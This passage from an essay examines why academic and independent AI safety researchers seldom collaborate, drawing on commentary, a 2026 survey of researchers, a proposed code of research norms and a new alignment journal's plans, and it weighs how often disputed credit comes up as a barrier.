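Krueger also mentioned access to the best models. Many researchers feel they have to join a company to get it, though Ford found that some company employees have little more access than academics do. This is a good explanation for why people leave universities, but it does little to explain why those who stay don't work with independents, who mostly lack access too.

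Ford disclosed that Transformer receives funding from Coefficient Giving, which since January 2024 has also given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI, including universities and many of the organisations she described. This funding gave her a reason not to criticise those organisations, which makes her criticism more credible.

Several readers who replied on Transformer's site thought she was out of date. One wrote that most fellows of the training programme MATS now publish at a main conference, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had offered academics £15 million in grants but could fund only half the projects it wanted to. In MATS's survey of its earliest cohorts, the most common publication was a LessWrong post, so habits may have changed. Another reader doubted that a fair comparison would favour academia. A third called academia "entirely captured and useless",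 which suggests that the contempt is mutual.

### The 2026 survey and interviews

Unlike Ford, who chose whom to quote, Bo and colleagues asked everyone they surveyed about the same list of obstacles. Their August 2026 study was about research with human participants, so it bears only indirectly on work between universities and independent researchers, but the survey covered collaborators, careers and publication.

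The 93 respondents included 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI's place in society, 25 who work on governance and 10 who work on ethical theory. They rated how much each obstacle had affected them on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of collaborators 1.7. Effects on publication and on careers averaged about 1. Technical researchers worked with other disciplines significantly less often than the social and governance researchers did.

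The survey did not ask about credit. If fear of losing recognition were widespread, the scores for careers and publication might have been higher, but respondents were thinking about whether to run studies on people, which can be very expensive. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Another dropped a planned $300,000 study after losing a grant.

In the interviews, a student in technical research guessed that there was "probably some prejudice" in the AI safety community, which thinks much of the good work has come from outside traditional academia. Another technical student avoided studies with human participants because she wanted her colleagues to accept her as a theorist and feared they would dismiss such studies as "'woman' research". She cared a great deal about recognition and worried about which kinds of work earned it, though nobody had taken credit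 for her own.

A manager at a non-profit gave ethics oversight as a reason for working with universities. Non-profits often have no formal ethics board, so the manager's organisation paid for fellowships for university students, whose institutions could provide the oversight. Universities and independent groups can work together in this way without settling who founded the field.

Fourteen of the 17 interviewees worked at universities, two at non-profits and one in industry, so the study provides little evidence about how independent researchers see the divide. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings together different kinds of safety and ethics researchers, so people who avoid such events were probably less likely to take part.

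### New rules and a new journal

Some people have responded by proposing common standards. In July, Navaie (2026), of Lancaster University, proposed a code of eight principles in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Under these principles, researchers would share their data and code, report failures as well as successes, arrange independent attempts to break important results and record what they don't know. Navaie hopes that outsiders could then check a claim without trusting the community that produced it.

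The code addresses the fear of spreading dangerous knowledge. Researchers could publish everything, remove the dangerous parts, share those parts only with vetted people, or delay release. A committee with at least two members from outside the project would normally decide. It would publish its members' names, the fact that something was being withheld, and the date of the next review. An independent researcher who now keeps a result private would have a way to let a professor examine it.

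The main drawback is cost, which was already the most common complaint. Navaie acknowledges that the extra work could favour well-funded groups and shut out researchers with few resources. He suggests funders set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for checking other people's results. He also asks much less of researchers doing exploratory work, who would only have to label their guesses, list their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest.

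Navaie's evidence that the field needs the code is thin. In a pilot, he examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. But replications usually come after publication, so a paper can rarely cite a replication of its own results. The code would do little to resolve disputes over credit. It calls for stable identifiers, which would make work easier to cite, but none of its principles requires researchers to look for earlier work on the same problem.

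The founders of a new journal are trying to make formal publication cheaper and faster instead. They announced the journal in March 2026 in *An Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) and hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission. In April, Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues explained that existing journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature, while conferences favour short-term gains in AI capabilities. Forums are fast, but usually only the most popular posts get a thorough expert review, and universities give experts little reward for writing one.

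They plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper and to publish a summary by one reviewer, normally signed, beside each article. Reviewers would get public credit for work that is usually anonymous. The founders worry that academics may see the payments as "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money". Some government employees and foreign students could not accept the payments.

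A commenter said that the language of the announcement seemed aimed at LessWrong's readers and not the wider scientific public, and listed phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "credibly status-accruing". The founders, who had meant to reach both, replied that this was "just how we tend to talk" and promised more conventional wording. In a later update, *The Alignment Journal*, they said they were inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

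### How often credit comes up

| Barrier | Who names it | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hobbhahn, Hilton and the new journal's founders | Mainly independents, who find academic venues slow |
| Cost of writing | Krueger's contacts and Byrnes; Bo and colleagues' respondents also put lack of time first | Independents most, since they gain less from papers |
| Jargon | Readers of Krueger's post and of the journal's announcement | Academics trying to read forum work |
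| Access to models | Krueger | Both groups, so it explains little of the divide |
| Stigma | Saphra and Krueger; one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees sees prejudice against academia | Both groups |
| Fear of spreading dangerous knowledge | Navaie; Saphra and Wiegreffe also report it among alignment researchers | Mainly people worried about existential risk |
| Disputed credit | One commenter under Krueger's post | People who publish only on forums |

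In this testimony, the fear of losing credit came up unprompted only once, as an argument for publishing formally. Ford mentions that machine learning researchers post preprints partly to avoid being scooped, but that is a worry about rivals in general. She also repeats the complaints about reinvented methods in interpretability. In a comment on Krueger's post, a reader from outside the community similarly complained that people were applying theories of complex systems to language models as if nobody had thought of it before. That reader was more upset about the wasted effort than about who got credit.

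This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody asked these researchers whether a dispute over credit had put them off working with someone. As Merton noticed, people who care about credit also often deny it. The samples are small too. If a tenth of researchers had avoided a collaboration for this reason, and half of those would mention it without being asked, there would still be a 42% chance that nobody in a random sample of 17 would bring it up.

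The people most likely to have such a story may also be the hardest to find. A researcher who posted an idea on a forum, saw it in an academic's paper without a citation and left the field would probably not have attended a safety conference in 2026 or still been reading LessWrong when Krueger asked why more people didn't publish.
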